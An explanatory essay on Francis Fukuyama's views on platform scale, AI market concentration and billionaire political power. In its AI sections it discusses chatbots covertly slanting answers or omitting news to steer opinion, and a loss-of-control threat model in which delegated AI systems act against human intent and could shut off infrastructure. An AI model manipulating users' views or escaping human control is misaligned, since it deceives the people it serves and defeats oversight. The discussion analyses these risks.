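# Francis Fukuyama on AI and the concentration of economic and political power

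## Fukuyama's case against large internet platforms

Francis Fukuyama is an American political scientist at Stanford University. He became widely known for his 1989 essay "The End of History?", which proposed that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government, and for his 1992 book *The End of History and the Last Man*. Much of his later work concerns how states and political institutions develop and why they decay. According to his Stanford profile, he has also worked at the RAND Corporation and served on the State Department's Policy Planning Staff and the President's Council on Bioethics. He writes a column, "Frankly Fukuyama", for the online magazine Persuasion. Since 2020 he has argued that the largest internet platforms endanger democracy because a few private owners can steer political debate, and he later applied arguments about scale to artificial intelligence.

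A platform here is an online service, such as Facebook, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter), that carries and ranks what its users post. Fukuyama developed his case against platforms while leading the Stanford Working Group on Platform Scale, which the university's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened in January 2020. CIPE's *Francis Fukuyama on the Future of Technology and Democracy* lists his co-authors on the group's report as Barak Richman, Ashish Goel, Roberta Katz, Doug Melamed and Marietje Schaake. They set out to study antitrust, the body of law that limits monopolies, but changed course. Antitrust was "really not the right lens", Fukuyama recalled at a 2021 conference, whose transcript Hendrix (2021) published as *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*. The group saw political power as the largest problem, while antitrust law deals mainly with economic harm.

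The *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, published in November 2020, states that five companies (Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple) have a degree of influence "that very few private entities have ever obtained previously". Fukuyama brought the argument to a wider public in two articles in 2021. He wrote *How to Save Democracy From Technology* with Richman and Goel for the magazine Foreign Affairs, and *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* alone for the Journal of Democracy. The second article identifies the threat as the platforms' power to "amplify or silence certain voices" on a scale large enough to change major political outcomes.

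### How a few platforms come to dominate

The argument begins with two mechanisms that make large firms larger. Economies of scale lower the cost per unit as output grows, which favors large producers. Network effects make a service more useful to each user as more people join. Suppose a social network spends $100 million a year on software, data centers and staff whatever its size, plus $1 for each member. Its spending per member falls from $101 with one million members to $2 with 100 million. The larger network is also more useful to each member, who can reach a hundred times as many people. A newcomer therefore has to spend far more per member on a less useful product until it catches up.

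Fukuyama, Richman and Goel argue that digital companies "compete for the market itself" rather than for a share of it. Data adds to the leading companies' advantage. Once Amazon or Google has information on hundreds of millions of people, it can enter an unrelated business and beat established firms that know less about their customers. A leading company can also buy rivals that might have overtaken it, as Facebook did with Instagram and WhatsApp. They conclude that first movers can make further competition impossible.

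"Impossible" is too strong. TikTok was on none of the group's lists in 2020, yet in a later column, *It's the Internet, Dummy!*, Fukuyama himself cites a Pew survey in which the share of TikTok's users who got news there rose from 22 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2023. Incumbents can evidently lose ground quickly. But TikTok's rise did not spread power very much, because TikTok became another very large platform with its own hidden ranking system. Its rise is consistent with the weaker claim that online markets tend to produce a handful of giants, though not always the same ones, and the rest of the argument depends only on that claim.

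When ProMarket asked Fukuyama in December 2020 which companies worried him, he named only Facebook, Google and Twitter, three of the report's five. He acknowledged that Twitter had the smallest reach but included it because it was "much more political." So the danger depends on both how many people a platform reaches and how much of a country's political conversation passes through it. Apple and Amazon are enormous, but they carry relatively little of that conversation.

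### Economic harm and political harm

In *Economies of Scale, Part III*, a later column for Persuasion, Fukuyama distinguishes the economic threat that any large firm poses from the political one. The economic threat, familiar from a century and a half of competition policy, is that a firm that controls a market can charge monopoly prices and use its position to hold back competitors. The political threat is that a large firm can use its money to gain influence by hiring lobbyists, funding think tanks and running public relations campaigns.

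In the Foreign Affairs article, Fukuyama and his co-authors consider it unsettled whether the technology giants leave consumers worse off. People value free search, email and social networking, even though they give up privacy to use them. Amazon has put small shops out of business and hurt large retail chains, but it also provides a service that many people could hardly have done without during the pandemic. Even Facebook's purchase of Instagram is hard to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Consumers would have gained if Instagram had stayed independent and grown into a real alternative to Facebook, but they would have lost if it had failed without Facebook's money and managers.

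The group then set the economic question aside because its political case did not depend on it. A platform could be cheap, efficient and popular and still hold too much power over public debate. The group therefore also thought that antitrust law, which in the United States focuses mainly on firms' effects on consumers, would not address the main problem.

The political harm goes beyond lobbying. An oil company or a bank can pay for influence, but its product is not itself political. The platforms, Fukuyama writes in the *Economies of Scale* column, "traffic in politics, opinion, and information", and can quietly shape political conversation in ways that older media companies never could. The *Foreign Affairs* article adds a separate danger from the personal data that platforms hold, which includes who their users' friends are, what they earn and many of the most intimate facts about them.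 A corrupt executive could use an embarrassing secret to coerce a public official, or a company could use its files to help a politicized Justice Department. The article presents both as possibilities and does not report actual cases.

### Control over what people see

Software on large platforms selects the small share of posts that most users see. In the Journal of Democracy essay (published in Portuguese as *Tornando a internet segura para a democracia*), Fukuyama writes that Twitter, Facebook and Google make thousands of decisions about content every day. Few people object when a company removes child pornography or incitement to terrorism. He thinks what the companies choose to display matters more. The companies design their algorithms primarily to generate revenue, and users cannot find out why they were shown a given post or which posts they missed.

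The Foreign Affairs article illustrates an owner's potential power with a hypothetical in which Rupert Murdoch, the conservative owner of Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, takes over Facebook or Google. Murdoch already had a great deal of political influence, but people who watch Fox News know what they are watching. At Facebook he could "subtly alter ranking or search algorithms" and shift people's views without their knowledge. Leaving would also be harder. A liberal who dislikes Fox can switch to MSNBC, a rival channel with liberal commentators, without losing anything, but one who leaves Facebook loses touch with the friends who stay, and with them a way to share news and organize politically. In this argument, network effects explain both why the platforms are large and why users who object to an owner's politics tend to remain.

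The last step in the argument is that voters can remove a government but have no similar power over a company. Fukuyama sees only two checks on private power: state regulation and competition among those who hold the power. Americans have traditionally distrusted the state, so they have usually preferred competition. If network effects weaken competition and no law limits how a platform ranks political speech, neither check restrains the platform.

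The case is thinner on how much an owner could achieve this way. The group fears that a platform could sway an election, "either deliberately or unwittingly" in the words of the Foreign Affairs article, which describes what the companies are able to do but gives no measurement of votes changed. Fukuyama later acknowledged, in the column on polarization, that numerous academic studies had found that social media deepens existing divisions without persuading people to switch sides. That finding is evidence against the idea that an owner could convert the public, but it counts less against the fear about elections, since a close result can depend on who votes and which stories people hear about, and neither requires anyone to change sides.

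### Why power ranked above misinformation

When the group wrote its report, public criticism of the platforms centered on false news, conspiracy theories and hate speech, and many critics wanted the companies to remove more of it. The group thought this was the wrong focus, partly for constitutional reasons. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting speech, with narrow exceptions such as incitement to violence, and it protects much false or hurtful speech. Fukuyama told the 2021 conference that public policy therefore cannot aim to eliminate such speech.

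He also had a democratic reason, which would apply even in a country with weaker speech protections. In the Journal of Democracy essay, Fukuyama calls the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election false and deeply harmful to American democracy. But tens of millions of Americans believed it, and he thought it neither acceptable nor practically possible to stop them from expressing their opinion. Someone has to persuade them. Policy can legitimately aim instead at the artificial boost that carries a fringe theory from an obscure part of the internet to a mass audience, and at the opposite power to make a legitimate view disappear.

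Someone still has to decide which content to promote and which to demote, and the group did not want companies or the state to do it. Fukuyama said in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that private corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" for it. They answer to shareholders and lack the competence to make fine political judgments about what counts as fake news. They also give in to pressure. At the conference, he said that Facebook in India had taken down a lot of content critical of the prime minister, Narendra Modi. The *Foreign Affairs* article gives the example of an American regulator deciding whether to block a president's tweet. Half the country would reject the ruling either way. The group proposed giving the choice to users through middleware, independent software that takes over the ranking and filtering of content from the platform.

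Robert Faris and Joan Donovan disputed this ordering of the dangers in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), a reply in the Journal of Democracy that objected to Fukuyama's "narrow definition of the problem." They have a point, and some of his own statements support it. At the 2021 conference, he listed the spread of misinformation, conspiracy theories and abuse as the political harms that concerned people most, and traced them to a business model that rewards whatever gets clicks. Later, after reading *Invisible Rulers*, a book on online influence by his former Stanford colleague Renée DiResta, he wrote in *It's the Internet, Dummy!* that the internet and social media had been "vastly more important drivers of polarization" than he had believed. One of his examples is a recommendation system that steered people interested in yoga toward anti-vaccine material, which could happen without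 any owner wanting it.

Fukuyama's case involves two problems. An owner may tilt public debate on purpose, or an algorithm built for profit may distort it with no political purpose. Concentration makes both worse, which is why Fukuyama can treat them together. But ending an owner's dominance is certain to solve only the first, because ten competing services that all depend on clicks could together do much of the same damage as one.

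### The loaded gun

The group's best-known image is about deliberate harm. Its report, as quoted by ProMarket, compares the platforms' growing political power to "a loaded weapon sitting on the table in front of us." Fukuyama, Richman and Goel write that the people on the other side of the table probably will not pick the weapon up, but that a democracy has to ask "whether it is safe to leave the gun there", where someone with worse intentions may find it.

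The comparison was aimed largely at people who were happy with what the platforms were doing. In late 2020 activists were pressing the companies to suppress conspiracy theories and pro-Trump material, and Twitter had begun to put warnings on Trump's claims of a stolen election. In the ProMarket interview, Fukuyama replied that someone could approve of every decision made by Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, and still have no lasting solution, since "maybe tomorrow Twitter will be bought by a conservative media empire." Elon Musk bought the company less than two years later. Fukuyama applied the same reasoning when Twitter suspended Trump's account after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He thought the suspension could be defended as a short-term response to the danger of violence. But he also thought that Trump's supporters, though legally wrong to call it censorship,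 had raised a fair question about a company that could effectively silence a sitting president.

Fukuyama considers the platforms' power dangerous even if its present owners use it well. At the conference, Hendrix read out a sentence from the Journal of Democracy essay: "No democracy can rely on the good intentions of particular power holders." Fukuyama draws this principle from constitutional thought. James Madison argued in the *Federalist Papers* that a society controls power by dividing it. The philosopher John Rawls held that fair rules are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing to whom the rules will apply. By that test, a rule for platforms should be acceptable to a liberal if Murdoch were in charge and to a conservative if Dorsey were.

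Fukuyama concedes that the American founders were writing about the state, but says their concern clearly applies to private power too. This step needs more argument than he gives it. A government can imprison its critics, while a platform can at worst bury what they post, and nobody has to open an account. The argument is more persuasive the harder a platform is to leave, so it depends on the earlier claim about network effects. The gun image is also limited, because a gun on a table does nothing until a person picks it up, whereas a ranking algorithm runs constantly and, as the yoga example shows, can do harm without anyone deliberately using it as a weapon.

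### The comparison with television

Three broadcast networks dominated American television in the 1950s and 1960s. Fukuyama told the 2021 conference that the scale of the internet platforms "rivals or possibly exceeds" that of the networks. If democracy survived the networks, one might ask why a platform like Facebook would threaten it.

Fukuyama answers that the networks operated under restraints. Broadcasters needed a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which used this power to enforce the Fairness Doctrine, a rule that required them to present opposing views on an issue. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969. Republicans attacked it as biased against conservatives, and the FCC dropped it in 1987. The networks also followed what Fukuyama calls "old-fashioned norms about media neutrality" in his 2025 column *Elon Musk and the Decline of Western Civilization*.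 He writes there that no such constraints bind the large platforms today.

In *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe*, Fukuyama and Grotto point out that most democracies have regulated television much more heavily than newspapers, which they left largely free of content rules because the newspaper market was usually decentralized and competitive. The large internet platforms don't fit this pattern, because they are concentrated like television but, in the United States, have the legal freedom of newspapers.

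Fukuyama has gone further and told CIPE that no earlier medium has exercised the platforms' power to amplify or silence voices. Their reach alone cannot justify that claim, given his own comparison with the television networks, but their secrecy comes closer to justifying it. Everyone who watched a network's evening news saw the same broadcast, so a rival, a politician or an ordinary viewer could notice a slant and complain. Platform users each get a different feed and cannot see what others were shown. The history of television also poses a problem for him, because a government rule about political content helped restrain the networks, and he thinks the United States is too polarized to adopt such a rule now.

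## Why he thinks AI concentrates power, and how he ranks that danger

Fukuyama bases his case against the platforms on economies of scale. He extended that reasoning to AI in *Economies of Scale*, a three-part series for American Purpose, the online magazine whose editorial board he chairs. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared between October 2023 and January 2024. According to its subtitle, the rise of generative AI makes scale and "concentrated economic power" a new challenge to democracies.

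### From the pin factory to AI

Fukuyama opens the essay, which has also circulated as *Generative AI*, with the pin factory from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A craftsman working alone could barely make one pin a day, but ten workers who each specialized in one step, such as pulling the wire or sharpening the point, could make 48,000. Nobody would organize work this way without customers for 48,000 pins, so Smith held that the size of the market limits the division of labor. Fukuyama adds that water transport gave European manufacturers larger markets, and wealth grew in port cities rather than on country estates. Cheap shipping and communications later let companies divide their work among thousands of suppliers in many countries. He presents AI as another sign that scale still matters.

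In the 1990s many people hoped that personal computers and the internet would instead give power to millions of ordinary users. Fukuyama grants that this partly happened, since information became cheaper and people could organize across borders. He gave a similar account in *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, a 2025 conversation with the podcast host Joseph Walker. Industrialism, he said, tended to concentrate power because it required large industries and mass production, whereas the idea behind the internet was to spread information and therefore power. He said the internet was "all too successful" at this and destroyed the basis of common factual knowledge.

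The complaints that the internet dispersed power and that it gave a few platforms too much are compatible, because anyone can publish online while a few companies decide what spreads. AI could easily follow the same pattern, with hundreds of millions of people using models that only a few companies can build.

Smith's factory does not fully explain why AI would concentrate power, because specialization does not always leave production in few hands. At the end of the series Fukuyama writes that AI "only intensifies this trend", meaning the growth of specialization, which makes people depend on more and more strangers. *Economies of Scale, Part II* contains a counterexample, watchmaking in the Swiss Jura. Frédéric Japy bought machines in 1776 to mass-produce watch movements, and some three decades later he was making 100,000 a year. But the region also owed its advantage to hundreds of small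 workshops that made parts and precision tools. Scale concentrates power only when a firm has to be very large to compete at all. Whether AI firms have to be that large depends mostly on what it costs to build a model.

### The cost of building a model

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra examined those costs in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a study of foundation models, which are large models that a company trains and then adapts to many uses. A company has to spend heavily on the key inputs, computing power, data and skilled researchers, before it has any customers. Serving another customer costs little by comparison, which favors the largest companies. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among the leading companies, but they warned that the market could tip, meaning that a lead would help one firm get further ahead until it dominated. They were also concerned about vertical integration,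 in which one firm controls several stages of production, such as the computing, the model and the applications that run on it, and can use its position in one stage to hold back rivals in another.

The comparison with platforms is only partly right. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, do have economies of scale, but every answer uses chips and electricity, so the cost of an extra user does not fall as close to zero as it does for a social network. Network effects, which made Facebook so hard to leave and were a large part of Fukuyama's 2021 argument, are much weaker for AI. A chatbot does not become more useful to someone because her friends use it, and she can switch to another without losing touch with them. Some things do make switching harder, such as a record of past conversations or business software built around one company's model.

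By late 2026 no single company dominated the market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still competing for the lead. They also face pressure from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have released capable ones, which a business can run on its own or rented computers instead of buying from a frontier lab.

This much competition counts against the prediction that one lab will control AI, though competition could weaken if training costs drive smaller companies out or if companies such as Moonshot stop giving their models away. It is consistent with a weaker claim, which the rise of TikTok did not disprove, that these markets produce a few very large companies whose ranking can change.

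The market for the chips that all the labs need is much more concentrated. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has kept more than half of its revenue as net income, which a firm with close competitors would find hard to do. Computing power also links the layers of the industry, because Google trains frontier models, designs its own chips and rents computing to others. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) argues that whoever controls the data, the computing power and the expertise controls the objectives that AI systems pursue.

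By Fukuyama's own test, however, the AI labs are more worrying than Nvidia. Their market positions are less secure, but they communicate directly with hundreds of millions of people. Nvidia poses the ordinary dangers of a large firm: it can charge high prices and hire lobbyists. It carries even less political conversation than Apple or Amazon, which he left off his list in 2020.

### Whether a chatbot's owner could steer opinion

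Fukuyama connected AI with hidden influence in a 2023 conversation with Mathilde Fasting of the Norwegian think tank Civita. American Purpose published an excerpt as *Democracy and the AI Revolution*. Social media companies already target people with advertising, and he said AI could make this targeting smarter and automatically change its approach once people noticed it. He had seen less pro-Ukrainian material on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it, and thought such subtle manipulation could have "cumulative effects over time".

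A chatbot's owner seems well placed to do this. A lab can change how its model answers through training or instructions users never see. Conversations are private, so a slant would be at least as hard to detect as one in a personalized feed. A chatbot can also answer a user's objections, which a ranking algorithm cannot.

Chatbots can change people's minds when they argue openly, but persuading people in secret is harder. Suppose an owner had a chatbot argue against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Many users would seldom raise it, so the chatbot would get few chances. If it kept raising the subject itself, it might persuade more people, but they would also be more likely to notice.

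In his remark about cumulative effects, Fukuyama also assumes that small nudges add up. But they might fade between conversations, or matter little compared with what people hear from friends, family and the news.

Fukuyama is at least as concerned about chatbots manipulating people by selecting information as by arguing. A chatbot could leave a scandal out of its summary of the news, or describe one candidate's record more fully than another's. Users would have no argument to notice or resist, and the effect could grow if they relied on one chatbot for most of their information. Even a small shift could matter in a very close election. Fukuyama's claim about AI and opinion is plausible, but his impression of Twitter is weak evidence for it.

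### How his ranking of the dangers changed

Fukuyama's early comments on AI focused on issues other than the concentration of power. In his April 2023 column, *AI, Technology, and Equality*, he considered whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created or turn out to be a great equalizer. When an audience member at the Civita event asked whether AI would speed up democratic decline, he named "two clear challenges": the manipulation just described, and uncertainty about what is real, because deepfakes make it hard to trust anything on the internet. He mentioned neither human extinction nor the small number of companies that build AI. This doesn't mean he denied the risk of extinction, but it was evidently not prominent in his thinking about AI and democracy.

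None of these texts puts concentrated ownership first among the dangers of AI, though the scale series, which followed within months, comes closest. In the third part, Fukuyama calls concentrated power and inequality the "first and most obvious problem," but he is ranking the problems of scale, not the dangers of AI. Much of the column concerns two other problems. Large markets give most of the rewards to a few stars, so a superb cellist competes with several hundred others for a place in the Richmond Symphony while listeners stream the New York Philharmonic. A society of specialists is also fragile, and he worries that children who can ask ChatGPT for a book review but cannot change a tire would be helpless if complex systems failed.

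By 2025 he was thinking about power in a different sense. When Walker pressed him for predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human cognitive abilities, Fukuyama mostly declined, saying that Thomas Edison could not have foreseen the uses of electricity either. He did say that "the big issue is going to be one of power", by which he meant whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions about other people, as he suspected they would.

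This remark draws on a theory of delegation that Fukuyama has developed since the late 1990s. Delegation here means handing the authority to decide to someone else or to a machine. While at RAND, he studied how the US Army had reformed itself after Vietnam, partly by borrowing from German practice. Under this approach, generals set broad aims and leave as much as possible to junior officers, because a lieutenant outside a village knows better what is happening there than a general 100 kilometers away. Toyota applied the same principle when it gave every assembly worker a cord that could stop the line. But in a 2013 article, Fukuyama argued that how much freedom subordinates should have depends on their capacity. A government can leave a great deal to the economists at the Federal Reserve, but it should give airport security screeners simple rules.

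Under the capacity rule, authority should grow with ability, so an organization should give an AI system more authority each time the system improves. This is troubling because ability alone was never enough to justify authority. The army can trust a lieutenant because he has been through its training, broadly shares its purpose and can be court-martialed. An AI system may be far more capable than the lieutenant without meeting any of these conditions.

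Fukuyama opened *Delegation and Destruction* (June 2025) by saying that he had come to "better appreciate the real dangers" of AI as he learned more about it. He distinguished two dangers. The first was misuse. People were already using AI to make fake videos, which filled his own Instagram feed, and could use it to raid bank accounts or attack basic infrastructure. The second was a threat to humanity's existence, which he now considered real. Organizations have to delegate to work well, but they risk losing control of those who act for them, and he wrote in Persuasion that "there is no way of maximizing both agent autonomy and central control". In the podcast version of the column, he predicted more bluntly that people will delegate too much authority to machines.

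Jerry Kaplan, whose predictions about robotaxis Fukuyama has recommended, called this "a wild exaggeration" in a comment below the column. He wrote that AI systems do not want anything, so they cannot go rogue in the usual sense, and that the real danger comes from malicious people who use them. He also expected the technology to need 10 to 20 years to mature and be productively integrated into organizations. That timetable looks much too slow now that AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His point about desires is more serious, but it misses the argument, because a system without desires can still do great damage if people have given it authority over a power grid or a weapon and it acts in a way nobody intended.

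In September 2026 Fukuyama published a column titled *Why I Changed My Mind About AI Risk*. Over the two years, his attention had shifted from the companies that own the machines to machines that escape human control. Some economists would rank these dangers in the opposite order. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political and economic risks, and *The Means of Prediction* places the key conflicts between groups of people rather than between humans and machines.

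The two dangers are connected, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. Power is spread more widely when several leading labs compete than when there is only one. But a lab or an army that fears a rival has a reason to let its machines act faster and with less supervision. Concentration might make restraint easier, since fewer people would have to agree to it, though it would also mean trusting those few.

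### Limits on AI and the power of its owners

Between those two columns, Fukuyama wrote one that seems to point the other way. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), he doubts that AI will raise annual growth from today's 2 to 3 percent to the 10, 15 or 20 percent that some people in the industry discuss. An economy growing at 15 percent a year doubles in about five years, compared with about 28 years at 2.5 percent.

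Fukuyama says he cannot judge whether AGI is possible but assumes it is for the sake of argument. Even then, he thinks, physical and political limits hold growth back, not a shortage of intelligence. Growth depends on building real objects, and the planet lacks the land, water and energy for 8 billion people to live like Americans. Designers also have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and no machine's simulations can fully replace that process. An engineer at a leading AI firm had suggested that AGI could bring clean water to poor cities. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, and that the obstacles are political. Residents do not want to pay for it, unionized workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to torn-up streets, and in some cities armed gangs profit from reselling water. A superintelligent machine might understand all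 this and still have "no way of overcoming" it.

The political argument is the strongest. The material argument assumes that growth means more physical goods, but Fukuyama told Walker that much future activity would go into things people do not traditionally think of as material production. He also mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a success without considering that it replaced a lot of slow laboratory work. Better simulation may not eliminate trial and error, but it can shorten it a lot.

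AI's owners could become very powerful even if AI changes the economy less than its makers expect, partly because power is relative. Google and Meta became giants while the American economy grew at ordinary rates. According to the same column, they did so because software scales easily, while makers of physical goods reach diminishing returns much sooner. An AI lab could therefore grow very large even if the wider benefits of AI arrived slowly. But customers will not pay indefinitely for benefits that do not appear, and a lab with huge training bills and disappointing sales would be weak. Fukuyama's skepticism about growth is therefore compatible with his fear of concentration only if AI is profitable enough to sustain the companies that sell it.

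The waterworks example is harder to reconcile with his fear of losing control, because a machine that cannot get a city to lay pipes does not sound like a threat to humanity. One reply is that the machine would not have to defeat anyone who had already given it authority. Another is that destruction, unlike building, does not usually require the consent of many people. An AI system could need the cooperation of unions, shopkeepers and a finance minister to supply a city with water, but no one's cooperation to shut the supply off.

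A lab's owner who wanted to reshape a country would also face political resistance. Fukuyama observed in 2023 that people protested China's zero-COVID policy even though machine learning let the state track where they went and whom they met. But unlike the machine in the waterworks example, a rich owner can respond to resistance by hiring lobbyists, financing candidates and buying newspapers, whether or not AI ever raises growth to 10 percent.

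## How owners turn wealth into political power: Musk and Ellison

Fukuyama takes his model of the politically powerful businessman from Silvio Berlusconi, the television magnate who first became Italy's prime minister in 1994. In a 2021 post for American Purpose, he predicted that historians who asked how Western civilization had collapsed would name Berlusconi as the chief villain. In his January 2025 Persuasion column, *Elon Musk and the Decline of Western Civilization*, he writes that Berlusconi invented the modern form of oligarchy, in which a rich man buys media companies, uses them to gain political office or influence, and then uses that position to protect his businesses.

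Fukuyama blames Berlusconi's success for Italy's failure to reform its institutions after its old political order collapsed at the end of the Cold War. Rich men in former communist countries copied the method, among them Igor Kolomoisky and Rinat Akhmetov in Ukraine and Andrej Babiš in the Czech Republic. They used profits from other businesses to buy declining media companies, which can make sense even if those companies never earn anything. Suppose a newspaper loses $10 million a year, but its friendly coverage of a minister wins its owner's construction firm contracts worth $50 million in profit. The owner can afford to keep the paper when an ordinary publisher could not, so struggling newspapers can end up with owners who want something from the government.

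### Musk's purchase of Twitter

Fukuyama thinks Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 to gain political influence, and that the many people who derided the purchase as bad business misunderstood its purpose. Under Musk, he writes, the platform went from slightly left of center to "a MAGA megaphone" for Donald Trump's movement, and Musk used it many times a day to broadcast his own opinions. Fukuyama believes that this and the $250 million Musk gave to the Trump campaign "did a lot to help Trump get elected". Trump then made Musk co-head of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was charged with cutting federal spending, even though the government's decisions matter enormously to Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. In 2020, Fukuyama's Stanford group had compared the political power of large platforms to a loaded gun that someone might pick up, and he thinks Musk has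 now done so.

Fukuyama's figure for the donations is, if anything, low. Cameron (2026), in *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence*, puts Musk's 2024 spending on Trump and other Republicans at more than $291 million. Musk's motive for buying Twitter is harder to establish. He tried to withdraw from the purchase in July 2022 and completed it only after the company sued him, which would be odd if he had planned to buy influence. He may have discovered the platform's political uses after he owned it. That would make Berlusconi a weaker comparison for Musk's intentions, but the danger Fukuyama describes comes from what an owner can do, whatever he originally wanted.

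Fukuyama does not estimate how many votes X or the donations changed. Trump also benefited from anger about inflation, and we cannot observe how the election would have gone without Musk.

### The 2026 midterms

Musk used both his platform and his money again in the midterm elections of November 2026, but this time Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) cites CNBC's total of $515 million for his spending on Republicans, while *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a lower count by Bloomberg. Of the 106 candidates Musk backed, 44 lost. The 62 winners are weak evidence of his influence, since some would have won without him.

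Musk's largest effort was in Texas. He put more than $200 million into the Senate race to help the Republican Ken Paxton against James Talarico, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). The economist Paul Krugman complained during the campaign that Musk had repeatedly promoted a refuted smear against Talarico and used his ownership of X to amplify it. In *Elon Musk Shows Us Why Oligarchy is a Danger*, Krugman (2026) wondered how many voters heard the smear but never the correction. Talarico told voters that Musk was "trying to buy Texas", and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1988.

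Musk said afterward that he felt foolish, but added that the result might have been "much worse" without his money. He could be right, but the defeat shows that a huge fortune and a large platform cannot reliably offset a government's unpopularity, since people know what they pay for gas regardless of what they see on X. In a November interview with Shikha Dalmia of The UnPopulist, Fukuyama attributed the swing mainly to inflation, tariffs and an unpopular war, and the Texas result largely to Hispanic voters who changed sides. He rated his happiness with the results at ten out of ten (Dalmia, 2026, *End of History Doesn’t Mean Civil Rights Gains Can’t Be Lost*).

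Political donations can buy influence even when the donor's candidates lose. Alex Keena, a political scientist interviewed in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026), argues that donations mostly determine which subjects a party talks about. A party that hopes for another half billion dollars in 2028 has a reason to avoid positions that Musk dislikes, even after a defeat. Musk can also afford to keep funding losing campaigns, since spending $515 million from a fortune of about a trillion dollars is like spending $50 out of savings of $100,000.

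### The trillion-dollar pay offer

In *Our Coming Plutocracy*, a September 2025 column, Fukuyama reported that the decline he had described in January continued "unabated". Tesla's board had just offered Musk shares worth up to a trillion dollars if the company met very ambitious targets. Fukuyama compared this sum with American GDP of about $28 trillion. The payout, he wrote, would imply that one man had contributed more than 3.5 percent of the nation's output while the other 340 million Americans produced the rest.

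The division is correct, since one twenty-eighth is about 3.6 percent, but the comparison is wrong because GDP measures what a country produces in one year, whereas Musk would earn the award over as long as ten years. Spread evenly over ten years, the award comes to $100 billion a year, or about 0.36 percent of a $28 trillion economy. Even that figure is not a share of national output, because Tesla's share price reflects the profits investors expect the company to make worldwide, far into the future, and an award of new shares shifts part of the company's value from other shareholders to Musk.

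Fukuyama's political point does not depend on the calculation. Comparing wealth with wealth makes more sense, and Krugman puts the 400 richest Americans' share of the country's wealth at about 4 percent. But he also cites a New York Times finding that 300 billionaires supplied 19 percent of all reported federal campaign contributions in 2024, so their share of political money was several times their share of wealth.

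*Francis Fukuyama Gets It Wrong—Again* (2025), an unsigned reply in the online magazine Splice Today, argues that America has survived more powerful men. John D. Rockefeller controlled nearly 2 percent of the economy and almost all of its oil, and the magnates of his time bought senators and sent armed guards against strikers. Democracy "bent but never broke", and the Progressive Era brought antitrust laws, labor protections and direct elections. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks one billionaire can destroy the republic. But the reforms came about because many Americans thought the magnates too powerful and acted against them, and might not have happened if those Americans had taken the reply's advice to stop worrying.

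Fukuyama thought the payout was unlikely. Tesla's shareholders approved the plan in November 2025, but Musk still has to meet the targets. His wealth grew even without the payout. After SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) called him a trillionaire, while Cameron, a few weeks later, called him a "near-trillionaire".

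The belief behind the sum, that a single person can create a trillion dollars of new wealth, disturbed Fukuyama more than the sum itself. He connects this belief with the novelist Ayn Rand's picture of progress as the work of solitary geniuses. He grants that Musk is a genius at industrial organization. But Tesla's engineers, designers, marketers and factory workers built the company together, and Fukuyama says Musk almost never credits them. He thinks that European and Japanese executives tend to see their own roles very differently, and that America's success has always depended on people's ability to trust one another and build organizations.

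A defender of the award could reply that shareholders only have to believe that Tesla would be worth much less if Musk left, not that he did everything. Fukuyama answers that a chief executive who needs a trillion dollars to stay focused on his own company probably shouldn't be running it.

### The Ellisons

The same column discusses Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, and his son David, whom Fukuyama considers closer to the Berlusconi model. He describes moves toward an empire that could eventually include Oracle, Paramount, Skydance, MTV, CBS, Warner Bros. Discovery (the owner of HBO and CNN) and The Free Press, an online publication founded by the journalist Bari Weiss. Larry Ellison supports Trump but does not seem to want office, though Fukuyama thinks David might. Whatever the Ellisons' ambitions, Fukuyama worries that two or three people could own so much that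 they "can help swing national elections".

Part of the plan soon happened. Paramount, which David Ellison runs, bought The Free Press in October 2025, and Weiss is now editor-in-chief of CBS News. That gives the family a say in who runs a major news organization. The Berlusconi pattern requires that the family has used CBS to help Trump and that he has done something for Oracle in return, and these events alone don't show either.

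Splice Today considers the comparison out of date. Berlusconi owned most of the few channels Italians could watch, whereas Americans get news from YouTube, TikTok, Substack, podcasts and independent blogs. Even if Ellison owned every major newspaper, he could not stop a story from spreading elsewhere. This is a strong objection to the idea that buying CBS or CNN would give the Ellisons anything like Berlusconi's control of the news. It is weaker against Fukuyama's larger argument, because the owners of YouTube and TikTok also control what spreads on them. Oracle acquired a 15 percent stake in TikTok's American business in January 2026, which is far from control but gives Ellison an interest in one of the alternatives to his own media.

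### Rule by the clever

Fukuyama also objects to the political beliefs of some technology billionaires. He told Walker in 2025 that Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen were "edging towards this belief in a kind of technocratic aristocracy", in which some people should rule others because they are smarter. He added that some of the billionaires had become openly anti-democratic.

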